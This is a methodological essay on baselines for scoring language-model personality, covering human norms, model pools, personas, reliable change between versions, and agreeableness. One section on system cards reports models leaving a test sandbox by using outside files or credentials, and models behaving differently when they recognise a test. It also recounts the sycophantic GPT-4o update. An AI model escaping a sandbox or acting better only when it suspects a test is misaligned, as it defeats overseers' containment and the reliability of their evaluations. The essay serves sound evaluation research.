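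The tester also chooses the spread, usually without meaning to, because the differences between personas, unlike those between people, depend on what somebody wrote. Most of the PersonaChat descriptions are about pets, food, jobs and hobbies. In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" to push each trait to one of nine levels. If half of a persona set scored 1 on a five-point scale and the other half scored 5, the standard deviation would be 2, and the model above would have a z-score of 0.1.

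To judge whether a model is unusual among models, a tester should average each model's pseudo-respondents and use the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation across all pseudo-respondents is the right unit for judging whether one character is unusual among the characters that models play. Publishing both takes no extra work and lets readers convert one z-score into the other.

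### Personas as substitutes for people

Many researchers use personas hoping that the answers will resemble those of a real population. Hu and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-72B take a Big Five test under six public persona sets and comparing the results with about a million people's answers. The personas helped, because without them the model gave the same answers on every run at temperature zero and only slightly more varied ones with random sampling. But the public persona sets still covered too little of the human range, with too few characters low in extraversion or emotional stability. If a norm group has too few anxious people, an ordinary level of anxiety will look high in comparison.

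To fix this, they fitted the personas to the human data. They had a model summarise individual users' blog posts, tweets and Reddit posts into over 160,000 personas, and had each persona take the test. They dropped the 30% whose answers were most overrepresented compared with people's. They then drew 5,000 from the rest, favouring personas whose answers were close to those of real respondents.

This reduced the mismatch with the human distribution by 38% to 50% across the models playing the characters, compared with each model's best existing persona set. The simulated distribution still did not fully match the human one.

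Fitting also helped mainly on the test used for it. The fitted set's mismatch was 29% lower than that of the unfitted pool it came from on the Big Five test, but only about 5% lower on three other questionnaires. Hu and colleagues report a 33% advantage over the best public set on those three, but the unfitted pool already had nearly nine tenths of that advantage. Writing personas from real people's posts helped on new questionnaires, and matching them to Big Five answers added little.

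This limits the usefulness of fitted personas for norms. To fit personas to a questionnaire, a tester needs human answers to it, and can compute human norms directly from those answers. Fitted personas would be most useful for a questionnaire that no suitable group of people has taken, but fitting has the least effect there.

Matching each trait's distribution also doesn't ensure that the traits correlate as they do in people. Hu and colleagues compared the correlations between traits in simulated and human answers. For the Big Five, the average error was 0.42 with the fitted personas, 0.44 with the unfitted pool and 1.04 with personas written by GPT-4o. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so even the smaller errors are large. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if their signs are opposite, so a keying error may partly explain the GPT-4o figure. These errors matter little when a tester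 scores one trait at a time. They matter more for a claim such as "unusually agreeable for someone so anxious", which depends on how the two traits are related in the norm group.

### Flat and stereotyped characters

Simulated people can vary too little or in the wrong way. They vary too little when different personas give the same answer. One of the models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, gave an identical answer to two of the items under all 1,250 prompts, which seems unlikely to happen with 1,250 real people.

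The characters can also be stereotyped if the model fills in whatever the description leaves out with its associations to a few words. This risk is greatest with short demographic descriptions. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck collected more than 540,000 answers from 12 models to a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, varying the persona's gender, age and religion. This design is good for finding stereotypes, because a difference between two personas that differ only in religion must come from how the model treats that label. For the same reason, it would be a poor way to build norms. The scores would include the model's assumptions about religious groups, and collecting more answers would only measure those assumptions more precisely.

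Longer descriptions seem to help. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) based its characters on 357 transcripts of structured interviews and found that their scores varied in a more humanlike way. But anyone who can interview several hundred people can also give them the questionnaire, and their own answers are better for norms than a model's imitation of them.

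### How models rate a typical human

A tester can ask a model to answer once as a typical human, instead of writing many personas, and use that score as the human average. *What do the AIs think of us?*, a June 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, highlighted a result of this kind in which every model rated a typical human as more neurotic than itself, by 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

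The result comes from EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, which covers 31 models and 13 questionnaires. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical human. The models also rated the typical human as less open, agreeable and conscientious than themselves. The 1.69 figure is from the same 50-item Big Five test that Shao and colleagues used.

The 1.69 is the difference between two scores that models produced without any human data, and either score could be far from the truth. Suppose a model scores 1.5 when answering as itself and 3.2 when answering as a typical human, while people really average 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its z-score is −2.1 against the simulated human but −1.5 against real people, because 0.5 of the 1.7-point gap comes from the model overestimating the human average.

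The other part could be flattery in the self-rating. EarthPilot collected 129,720 answers in 4,324 requests, an average of 30 items per request. In Salecha and colleagues' test of GPT-4, increasing the number of items per prompt from one to twenty lowered neuroticism by 0.85 points, about half of the 1.69-point gap. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, the bias was generally stronger in larger and more recent models. Running both versions with one item per request would show how much of the gap remains.

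The comparison also lacks a human control. People may well rate the typical person as more anxious than themselves, and if their gap were as large, the models' ratings would merely resemble people's. The agreement among 31 models adds little evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text.

Even so, the result is a good reason not to use a model's idea of a typical human as a norm. The persona sets that Hu and colleagues examined contained too few emotionally unstable characters, whereas the typical human in EarthPilot's data is markedly neurotic. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that a model given a persona with three dogs and a guitar gives its usual calm answers because nothing in the description contradicts them, while a model asked about humans in general describes what humans are reputed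 to be like. If so, the wording of the request could determine whether a model scores as calmer or more anxious than the simulated people it is compared with.

### Where simulated respondents are the right baseline

Simulated respondents are a sensible norm group when the question is about the characters a model plays. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to businesses that write their own system prompts may want to know whether its tests of the default model describe what users will encounter. It could collect 200 of those prompts, give the model the same questionnaire under each, and see where the default model's scores fall among the results.

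If the default scores 4.5 for agreeableness and 190 of the 200 customized versions score lower, the default is at the 95th percentile of those versions. Tests of the default would then overstate how agreeable the product is in use. For this comparison, the personas have to resemble the prompts that customers write, which the company can check by reading those prompts. The personas don't have to resemble people.

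## Scoring a model against its own earlier versions

When a developer replaces a model with a newer version, companies that build products on the model want to know whether the new version will treat their customers differently. They can give both versions the same test and use the old version's score as the baseline. This norm group has only one member, so it has no spread and they can't compute a z-score. Instead, they compare the change in score with the measurement noise.

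Two versions of a model probably interpret a questionnaire more similarly than a model and a person do, so a lack of measurement invariance is less of a worry. But training can change response bias as well as traits, so the tester should run the forward-reverse check on both versions.

### Changing only the model

The items, answer options, prompts and settings have to be the same for both versions. Shao and colleagues left the temperature at each developer's default, which makes sense for testing products as sold. Using the default is risky when comparing versions, because a developer can change it between releases.

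The tester also needs each model's exact identifier, because a short name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a newer release from one month to the next. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model that helped evaluate questionnaires as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which refers to one dated release.

Both versions should take the test in the same period, ideally with alternating requests, so that any change in the developer's servers or filters affects both. If a language model grades the replies, the same one has to grade both sets.

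Even an exact identifier may not guarantee which model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request, an older Opus model answers it instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A tester who gives both versions a question about risky laboratory work could therefore be comparing an Opus reply with a Fable reply, and could wrongly conclude that the model has become bolder when the filter has become looser.

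### The reliable change index

Psychologists have the same problem with patients, whose scores differ before and after therapy partly because questionnaires are imprecise. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divided the change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce. This is the reliable change index:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff

S_diff = SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

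Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores before and after, SD is the standard deviation among people, and the reliability is the correlation between two sittings of the test. The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error. *Reliable change criterion calculator* notes that the original 1984 version left it out. Two other researchers corrected this in 1986.

In Jacobson and Truax's example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of .80. The standard error of the difference (S_diff) is 4.74, so the reliable change index (RC) is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16. If the patient had not changed, an RC beyond ±1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the patient has very probably changed.

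The reliability in this formula comes from testing a group of people twice, so it is no guide to the noise in a model's scores. A tester can measure that noise directly by testing the model many times:

RC = (M₂ − M₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M is a version's mean score, s is the standard deviation of its repeated scores, and n is the number of repetitions. Each version has its own s because one may answer less consistently than the other. *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* likewise favours a formula that allows patients' first and second scores to have different variances.

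Suppose the old version averages 4.30 for agreeableness and the new one 4.38. Each average covers ten wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings.

- standard error of the change: √(0.05²/10 + 0.05²/10) = 0.022
- RC: 0.08 / 0.022 = 3.6

The change is detectable because 3.6 is well above both the usual cutoff of 1.96 and the cutoff of about 2.1 needed with only ten scores per version. A tester who compares twenty traits needs a stricter cutoff, because on average one will pass a 5% test by chance.

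### Which variation counts as error

The result depends heavily on what the tester varies. The error term should include every source of variation the conclusion is meant to hold across.

Suppose the tester had used one wording and run it 300 times on each version, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. The standard error of the change would be 0.10 × √(2/300) = 0.008, and the same rise of 0.08 would have an RC of 9.8. But if a different wording would typically move each version's average by 0.05, independently of the other's, the real uncertainty about the change is about 0.07 and RC is about 1.1. Running the same wording another 3,000 times would shrink the standard error of 0.008 but barely reduce the uncertainty of 0.07, because nearly all of that comes from the choice of wording.

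Repeated runs of a single prompt support only a claim about that exact prompt, such as the one a company uses in its product. For a claim about the model in general, the tester needs several wordings and should use the same ones for both versions. Some wordings may raise both versions' scores, but this shared effect cancels out if the tester computes the change separately for each wording. If the changes for ten wordings average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error is 0.04/√10 = 0.0126 and RC is 0.08/0.0126 = 6.3.

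Two languages are too few to estimate a standard deviation from, so it is better to compute separate RCs for English and Chinese. If agreeableness rose in English and fell in Chinese, an average would hide both changes.

The same two versions can have an RC of 1.1 or 9.8 depending on the method, so "significant change" means little unless the method is given. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* recommends that researchers fully describe how they estimated reliable change, and the advice applies at least as much to models as to patients.

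### Detectable changes can be small

The model's rise from 4.30 to 4.38 is 3.6 standard errors. If people's scores average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the rise is only 0.11 of a human standard deviation and moves the model from the 80th percentile to the 83rd, a change few users would notice.

Jacobson and Truax gave a similar warning about therapy. If an obesity treatment makes people lose two pounds on average, and the amount varies little from person to person, the effect is statistically large but still trivial. They therefore also required that the patient end up in the normal range. In their example, patients average 40 and well people average 60, so one possible cutoff is the halfway point of 50. The patient who reached 47.5 has reliably improved but is still below that cutoff.

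No population of healthy models exists to supply a cutoff, so the tester can decide beforehand how large a change would matter or take a limit from the developer's written specification. A rise that is small by human norms can still change the model's rank among competing models. If scores across models have a standard deviation of 0.12, a rise of 0.08 is two thirds of a standard deviation.

Looking at the individual items also helps. On a ten-item scale, a rise of 0.08 in the average means a total rise of 0.8 points. A single item could account for all of it, in which case the tester should report a change on that item rather than in agreeableness.

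### Version comparisons in system cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested the model and often compares it with earlier ones. These cards rarely use personality questionnaires. They mostly report how often a model shows a particular behavior in simulated situations, which is closer to what users care about.

Anthropic, for instance, ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security lists how often each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected a second series, the share of transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audits in which a model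 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Transcripts affected by test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | not listed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |
| Opus 5 | not listed | 32% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |

If each model ran each scenario once, the drop from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 is about 17 standard errors, and it is also large in practical terms. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is a third of a standard error, which is too small to rank one above the other.

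The second series makes the first harder to interpret. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a version that recognizes tests more often will score better even if it treats real users the same. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and 4% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 35% of test conversations as tests, the tester measures flattery in 7.9% of them. If a new version recognizes 43%, the figure falls to 7.4%. The new version looks slightly less sycophantic, but it still flatters real users in 10% of conversations.

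An increase of this size can't explain the sandbox result. Even if Mythos 5.1 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and so left in 32% of the other scenarios, raising its awareness from 35% to 43% would only lower its overall rate of leaving from 21% to 18%. This assumes that awareness is as common in the sandbox tests as in the audits, but it could be much more common. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but hardly estimates how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. A tester could estimate this effect by making more and less realistic versions of the same scenarios and comparing the scores.

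*Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), an extract from an Anthropic page, reports that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. Readers also need the starting rate to interpret these relative changes, because an 80% reduction could be a big improvement from 50% to 10% or a minor one from 1% to 0.2%. Opus 4.1 is also a suitable baseline only for Opus 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so comparing it with an older Opus mixes the effect of a new generation with the effect of size.

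Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results on election integrity were slightly lower than those of Opus 5, but within the margin of error. This is a good way to report a small difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as "very low" but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Giving both the level and the direction of change is a good habit, because either one alone would mislead readers.

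### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that its automated evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation tracking sycophancy when it decided to release the update.

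A version comparison should have caught this easily, because the old version was still running and the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice. But a comparison can only detect changes in what it measures, so good scores on other tests could not rule out a change in sycophancy. Developers have since paid the trait more attention. Anthropic, for example, gave it its own section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

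Outsiders can run such checks too. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions* describes a project that gives a fixed set of prompts to successive versions of a model. In five of the prompts, the user states a position and then pushes back against the model's reply. Five prompts are enough to detect a change as drastic as GPT-4o's but too few to detect subtle ones. If the old version gives in on one of the five and the new version on three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

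### Small steps that add up

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose a tester ignores changes below 0.25 points, and agreeableness rises by 0.08 with each release. No release triggers a warning, but after five releases the score has gone from 4.30 to 4.70. That moves the model from the 80th percentile to the 92nd on the same human norms.

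The change from one version to the next can even be too small to detect. With a standard error of 0.022, a rise of 0.03 has an RC of 1.3, which a tester would rightly attribute to noise. Five such rises add up to 0.15, and the RC between the first version and the last is 6.7.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi raises a related worry about dangerous biology skills, which Anthropic assesses at each release. Commenting on another modest increase, thezvi writes, "The frog continues to boil." thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't need the next level of precautions, but asks what score would have triggered them. The same question applies to traits, because if nobody has set a limit in advance, evaluators can always judge the latest change acceptable on the grounds that it is small.

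Developers can keep one old version as a permanent anchor and compare every release with both the anchor and the previous release. Comparison with the previous release shows what an upgrade will change for current users, while the anchor reveals drift that has built up over many releases. An absolute limit, such as a maximum rate of flattery, is also useful in case the anchor was already too sycophantic.

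### Baselines that disappear or change

Developers eventually retire old models, so the anchor may become impossible to retest. The tester should therefore save every answer with its full prompt and settings. Saved answers let a later tester correct the keying, drop an item or regrade the replies, but they can't show how the old version would have answered a new question.

Answers from a model's earlier versions are comparable with new answers only if the rest of the set-up hasn't changed. A useful control is an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and keep. If the tester runs the same copy at every session and its scores change, the test conditions must have changed.

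Developers also revise their tests. Anthropic, for example, evaluated Claude Opus 5 on an updated version of its test for influence campaigns, so readers can't compare the results with earlier models' scores on the old version. When a test has to change, the tester should run at least one model on both versions to see how much the new one shifts the scores.

Shao and colleagues' two rounds of testing lack this overlap. They used one prompt wording in April 2026 and another in June, so, as they acknowledge, their data can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of model updates between the rounds. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini scored similarly both times, so both effects were probably small for those two models.

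Suppose a model scores 4.30 with one wording in April and 4.45 with a second wording in June. Repeating the first wording in June would separate the effect of the new wording from changes over time. If the repeat gives 4.40, then 0.10 of the rise comes from changes over time and 0.05 from the wording.

A chatbot can change even when its model stays the same. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by editing the system prompt on claude.ai. A tester who uses the API doesn't get that system prompt, so the scores wouldn't reflect the fix or any later edits to the prompt. Testers who want to score a chatbot should use the same product the public uses and report the test date.

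### The untuned model as a baseline

A chatbot starts as a model trained only to continue text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The untuned model can also serve as a baseline, and comparing the two shows what the tuning changed.

Lee and colleagues made such comparisons with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from human questionnaires into everyday situations. In one, a user finds that inviting friends on walks makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Each question has four options, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it. The score is the percentage of probability the model assigns to the two high options, so random guessing gives 50. Lee and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so an untuned model doesn't have to produce a properly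 formatted reply.

On TRAIT, GPT-4 scored 86 for agreeableness and GPT-3.5 scored 72, a significant difference. GPT-4 scored lower on narcissism (8 against 23) and neuroticism (24 against 36). Both models are now old, but the results show that successive versions from one developer can differ considerably. TRAIT has no human norms, so it is unknown how large a 14-point difference would be between people.

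Lee and colleagues also report that tuned models averaged 78.3 for agreeableness and untuned ones 66.7. These averages cover different sets of models, and the two highest scorers, GPT-4 and Claude, have no untuned counterparts in the comparison. Among the matched pairs, agreeableness fell from 74 to 72 between Mistral 7B and its tuned version but rose from 71 to 77 for Llama 3 8B. In a separate experiment, tuning Llama 2 7B on example conversations raised its agreeableness score by 22.9 points.

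Part of that last increase may have little to do with agreeableness. Untuned Llama 2 scored 53 for agreeableness and between 42 and 48 on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, all close to the 50 that guessing would give. Tuning may therefore have raised the agreeableness score partly by teaching the model to answer the questions at all. The untuned model wasn't guessing on every trait, though, because it scored 76 for conscientiousness. Before using an untuned model as a baseline, a tester should check that its scores on several traits are clearly different from chance.

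A second round of tuning, on pairs of replies ranked by quality, changed Llama 2's agreeableness by only 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the data used in that round, which contained nearly equal amounts of agreeable and disagreeable text, whereas the example conversations leaned towards agreeable text. Training on preferences can still change a model's character. OpenAI partly blamed the GPT-4o episode on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

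## Is the model unusually agreeable?

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait that covers how kindly and cooperatively someone treats others. High scorers tend to be sympathetic, polite and forgiving, while low scorers tend to be blunt, suspicious or quarrelsome. An agreeable colleague can still turn down a bad idea politely, so a high score doesn't mean that a model agrees with people or flatters them.

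Agreeableness scales from different tests can measure rather different things. Many questionnaires divide the trait into narrower parts called facets. The BFI-2 divides it into compassion, respectfulness and trust, while the IPIP-NEO-300 uses trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty and sympathy. The HEXACO assigns modesty to honesty-humility and much of sympathy to a trait called emotionality, so its agreeableness scale is mostly about patience and forgiveness.

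### One score, four results

Suppose a model averages 4.20 on a five-point agreeableness scale. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline's average | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 3.75 | standard deviation 0.70 | z = +0.64, 74th percentile |
| Model pool | 4.45 | standard deviation 0.12 | z = −2.1, 2nd percentile |
| Pseudo-respondents | 3.30 | standard deviation 0.90 | z = +1.0, 84th percentile |
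| Previous version | 4.05 | standard error of the change 0.05 | up 0.15, or 3 standard errors |

The scored model is more agreeable than most people but less agreeable than most models in the pool. Both results can hold because the pool's average of 4.45 is one human standard deviation above the human average. A typical model in the pool would therefore be at the 84th percentile of people, while the scored model is at the 74th.

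Each result supports one sentence and invites another that is false or unsupported:

| Baseline | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | "It rates itself as more agreeable than about three quarters of the norm group rated themselves." | "It treats people more kindly than most people do." |
| Model pool | "It rates itself 0.25 points below the average model, which is unusually low for this pool." | "It is a disagreeable model." |
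| Pseudo-respondents | "Its default character scores higher than about 84% of the characters it was told to play." | "It is more agreeable than 84% of people." |
| Previous version | "Its score has risen by more than measurement noise would explain." | "It is now much more agreeable." |

Against human norms, the model's agreeableness score has risen only about a fifth of a standard deviation since the previous version, from the 67th percentile to the 74th.

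Facet scores can explain a surprising result. Here is one way the same model could arrive at 4.20 on a test with the BFI-2's facets:

| Facet | Model | Average person | Average model in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.80 |
| Respectfulness | 4.80 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.00 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| All three | 4.20 | 3.75 | 4.45 |

The model's low agreeableness score (z = −2.1) comes entirely from trust. It matches its rivals on compassion and respectfulness, though anyone who saw only the z-score would probably expect it to be rude. A company that wants a chatbot to check refund claims might consider low trust an advantage.

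### Scores of current models

The nine recent models that Shao and colleagues tested generally scored higher on agreeableness than people, and their scores varied less. Agreeableness was still one of the scales that separated the models most clearly. Some of the largest gaps were between Doubao-Seed-1.8 and both Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The gaps are small compared with the differences between people but large compared with the differences between repeated runs of one model.

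AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) also describes a shared profile of high agreeableness and conscientiousness among current chat models. The report is self-published, but it agrees with what Shao and colleagues found.

Contreras gave his 25 models the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) as well as his own questionnaire, again asking every item 30 times. Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored at the low end for agreeableness. He reports these scores relative to the pool of models, so both could still have scored above the average person.

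His human raters also scored the same two models as the most guarded, and they found Nova the least responsive to the user's situation. Perhaps low self-rated agreeableness reflects something that users notice. But two models picked out after the fact are weak evidence, and the correlation across all 25 would be a much better test.

Models that rated themselves as more agreeable tended to score lower on Contreras's Deference scale (r = −.42), though the correlation was not significant after he corrected for testing 25 pairs of traits. Part of the correlation may arise because both scales cover warmth. Four of the 26 Deference items are about warmth, such as using encouraging language, and agreeing with them lowers the Deference score. A model that describes itself as warm would therefore score as both more agreeable and less deferential.

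### Changing the questionnaire

A verdict on whether a model is unusually agreeable isn't worth much if it depends on which questionnaire the tester picked. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* lets us check this, because it reports agreeableness for five models on five questionnaires. The models are old, but they illustrate a problem that isn't specific to them.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average |
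|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.92 |
| HEXACO, 100 items | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.30 |
| Mini-IPIP, 20 items | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.26 |
| IPIP-NEO, 60 items | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.38 |
| TIPI, 10 items (scored 1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.76 |

The ranking of the models depends on the questionnaire. GPT-4 is the most agreeable, or tied for most agreeable, on three of the questionnaires, but the least agreeable on the TIPI. Llama 3 is the least agreeable on three and the second most agreeable on the TIPI. With these five models as the reference population, GPT-4's z-score is +1.1 on the IPIP-NEO and −0.9 on the TIPI.

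The TIPI should count least here because it has only two items per trait, so a single odd answer can change the result. Without the TIPI, GPT-4 ranks first or ties for first on every test except the HEXACO. The middle of the ranking is still inconsistent. Llama 3.2, for instance, comes last on the Mini-IPIP and second on the HEXACO. On the BFI-44, all five models are within 0.2 points of one another, so their order on that test means very little.

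The models' average agreeableness score also differs between questionnaires, at 4.38 on the IPIP-NEO and 3.30 on the HEXACO, although both use a five-point scale. A tester who compared both averages with the invented human norms above would get z-scores of +0.9 and −0.6, and would conclude that the same models are both more and less agreeable than people. Each score should be compared with human norms from the same questionnaire. The HEXACO's narrower definition of agreeableness probably explains part of the gap. A model may score higher on items about being kind than on items about forgiving people who have wronged it, because nobody has wronged it.

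Even those norms would fit these scores imperfectly. To keep the models from recognising the tests, the researchers had GPT-4o reword every item and accepted each new version that software rated as similar enough in meaning to the original. A slightly softer or stronger statement, which people would have answered differently, can easily pass such a check. Rewording may reduce contamination, which Han and colleagues found to be strong for the BFI-44, but it weakens the link to the human data.

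### How firm is the pool result?

In Contreras's pool, the BFI-44's agreeableness scale had a Cronbach's alpha of .631, lower than openness (.781), conscientiousness (.715) or neuroticism (.797). Alpha can be turned into a margin of error for a single model's score:

standard error = SD × √(1 − alpha) = SD × √(1 − .631) = 0.61 SD

The 95% band is 1.96 times as wide, or about 1.2 pool standard deviations either way. If the invented pool had this reliability, the band around the z-score of −2.1 would run from −3.3 to −0.9. The model is probably below the pool's average, but we can't tell from the data whether it is slightly cool or an extreme outlier. Multiplying the z-score by the reliability, as with Llama's guardedness rating earlier, gives a best guess of −1.3.

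Comparing two models is even less certain, because both scores contain error. The scores must differ by about 1.7 pool standard deviations to be significantly different at the 5% level. Most pairs of models in a pool differ by less than that, so a full ranking by agreeableness would consist mostly of ties.

More runs wouldn't help, because the remaining error comes from the choice of items: the scale has nine, and a different nine about the same trait would put the models in a somewhat different order. The remedy is a longer test. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which a scale has to grow to reach a target reliability:

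factor = target × (1 − alpha) / (alpha × (1 − target)) = .90 × .369 / (.631 × .10) = 5.3

Reaching .90 would take about 47 items of similar quality. The 60 agreeableness items of the IPIP-NEO-300 might be enough, though they may not work equally well on models.

An alpha estimated from only 25 models is imprecise. A standard 95% interval around .631 runs from about .37 to .81, so the band could be as narrow as 0.9 pool standard deviations or as wide as 1.6. The low alpha may also be due more to the pool than to the questionnaire, since alpha falls when respondents are nearly alike.

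Dropping items just to raise alpha would be a mistake, as Contreras's extraversion results show. The full scale had an alpha of only .167, while the forward-keyed items alone had .932. But response bias can raise alpha on forward-keyed items, so the higher figure doesn't prove that they are a better measure. For agreeableness, he kept both forward- and reverse-keyed items, and an alpha of .631 on that nearly balanced scale is more believable than .93 would be on a scale with only forward-keyed items.

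### How firm is the human result?

The choice of items matters much less when the model is scored against people. A band of 1.2 standard deviations in the invented pool is only 0.14 points on the answer scale, because the pool's standard deviation is 0.12. Among people, 0.14 points is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the z-score of +0.64 becomes a range from +0.44 to +0.85, or from the 67th percentile to the 80th.

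This calculation leaves out items on which all models differ from people. For example, one BFI-44 item is about starting quarrels. A chatbot replies to messages and rarely has the chance to start one, so nearly every model can deny the item, whatever its manner. Such an item raises all models' scores relative to people's without making the models inconsistent with one another, so alpha among models can't reveal the problem.

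Self-flattery is a bigger threat, though it affects the comparison only if people and the model inflate their scores by different amounts. If both add 0.3 points to their agreeableness scores, the z-score doesn't change. If people add 0.3 and the model adds 0.75, the extra 0.45 accounts for the entire difference between the model's score and the average person's.

An effect of that size is plausible, since Salecha and colleagues raised GPT-4's agreeableness score by 0.77 points by changing the prompt layout. The effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

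Shao and colleagues sent one item per request, but their prompt began by naming the questionnaire, and that kind of announcement was enough to shift GPT-4's scores. Socially desirable answers could therefore be inflating current models' agreeableness scores by a fair amount. People in the norm group also give such answers, and it is unclear how much of the inflation this cancels out.

In the pool comparison, by contrast, self-flattery cancels out if every model inflates its score by the same amount. If the amounts differ, even small differences matter because the pool's scores have a narrow spread. A model that inflates its score by 0.25 points less than the others would get the z-score of −2.1 in the example, and so look disagreeable, even if it treated users exactly as the others do.

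### Claims that depend on the baseline

In the example, "unusually agreeable" describes the model poorly under every baseline. Under IPIP's half-a-standard-deviation convention, +0.64 counts as "high" relative to people, but one person in four scores higher. The model is below average for its pool. Its lead over the pseudo-respondents depends on which characters the tester wrote, and the comparison with its previous version shows only that it has changed.

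The model scores as more agreeable than the average person but less agreeable than the other models in the pool, and each result holds only for that comparison. There is real evidence that current models as a group describe themselves as more agreeable than people do, at least on the 50-item IPIP test. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 suggest checking the model's lower score relative to other models on a second questionnaire before anyone acts on it. None of the four baselines supports a claim about how the model treats its users, because all of them compare self-descriptions.

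The claim that the model describes itself as agreeable doesn't depend on a norm group. Its 4.20 is well above the middle of the scale, as are most of the scores in the five-questionnaire table. Only Llama 3's 2.9 on the HEXACO is below the middle. The claim is still weak, because the wording of the items also affects the scores.

The direction of a change also doesn't depend on the reference population, as long as the norms stay fixed. A rise from 4.05 to 4.20 is a rise of 0.21 standard deviations against people, 1.25 against the pool and 0.17 against the pseudo-respondents. If the tester updates the pool between releases, the model's raw score can rise while its standing against the pool falls. For example, if the rivals' average rose by 0.30 in the same period, the model would score higher than before but be further behind them.

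## Is the model unusually risk-seeking?

Agreeableness scores come from self-descriptions, but researchers also measure risk-taking with tasks in which the respondent chooses between a gamble and a safer option. Testers can calculate which option pays more on average, so they can compare the respondent's choices with that fixed benchmark as well as with a norm group.

### Questionnaires and gambles

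Risk questionnaires measure how willing someone is to take risks, in general or in a specific situation such as white-water rafting. One of them, the DOSPERT, has separate scales for gambling, investment, recreation, health, ethics and social life. These scales measure very different things. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a recreational risk-taker who goes skydiving without hesitation, an ethical risk-taker who cuts corners for a bigger payoff, and a social risk-taker who voices unpopular opinions in public. If a tester averaged the six scales, a model that voices unpopular opinions but never cuts corners could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

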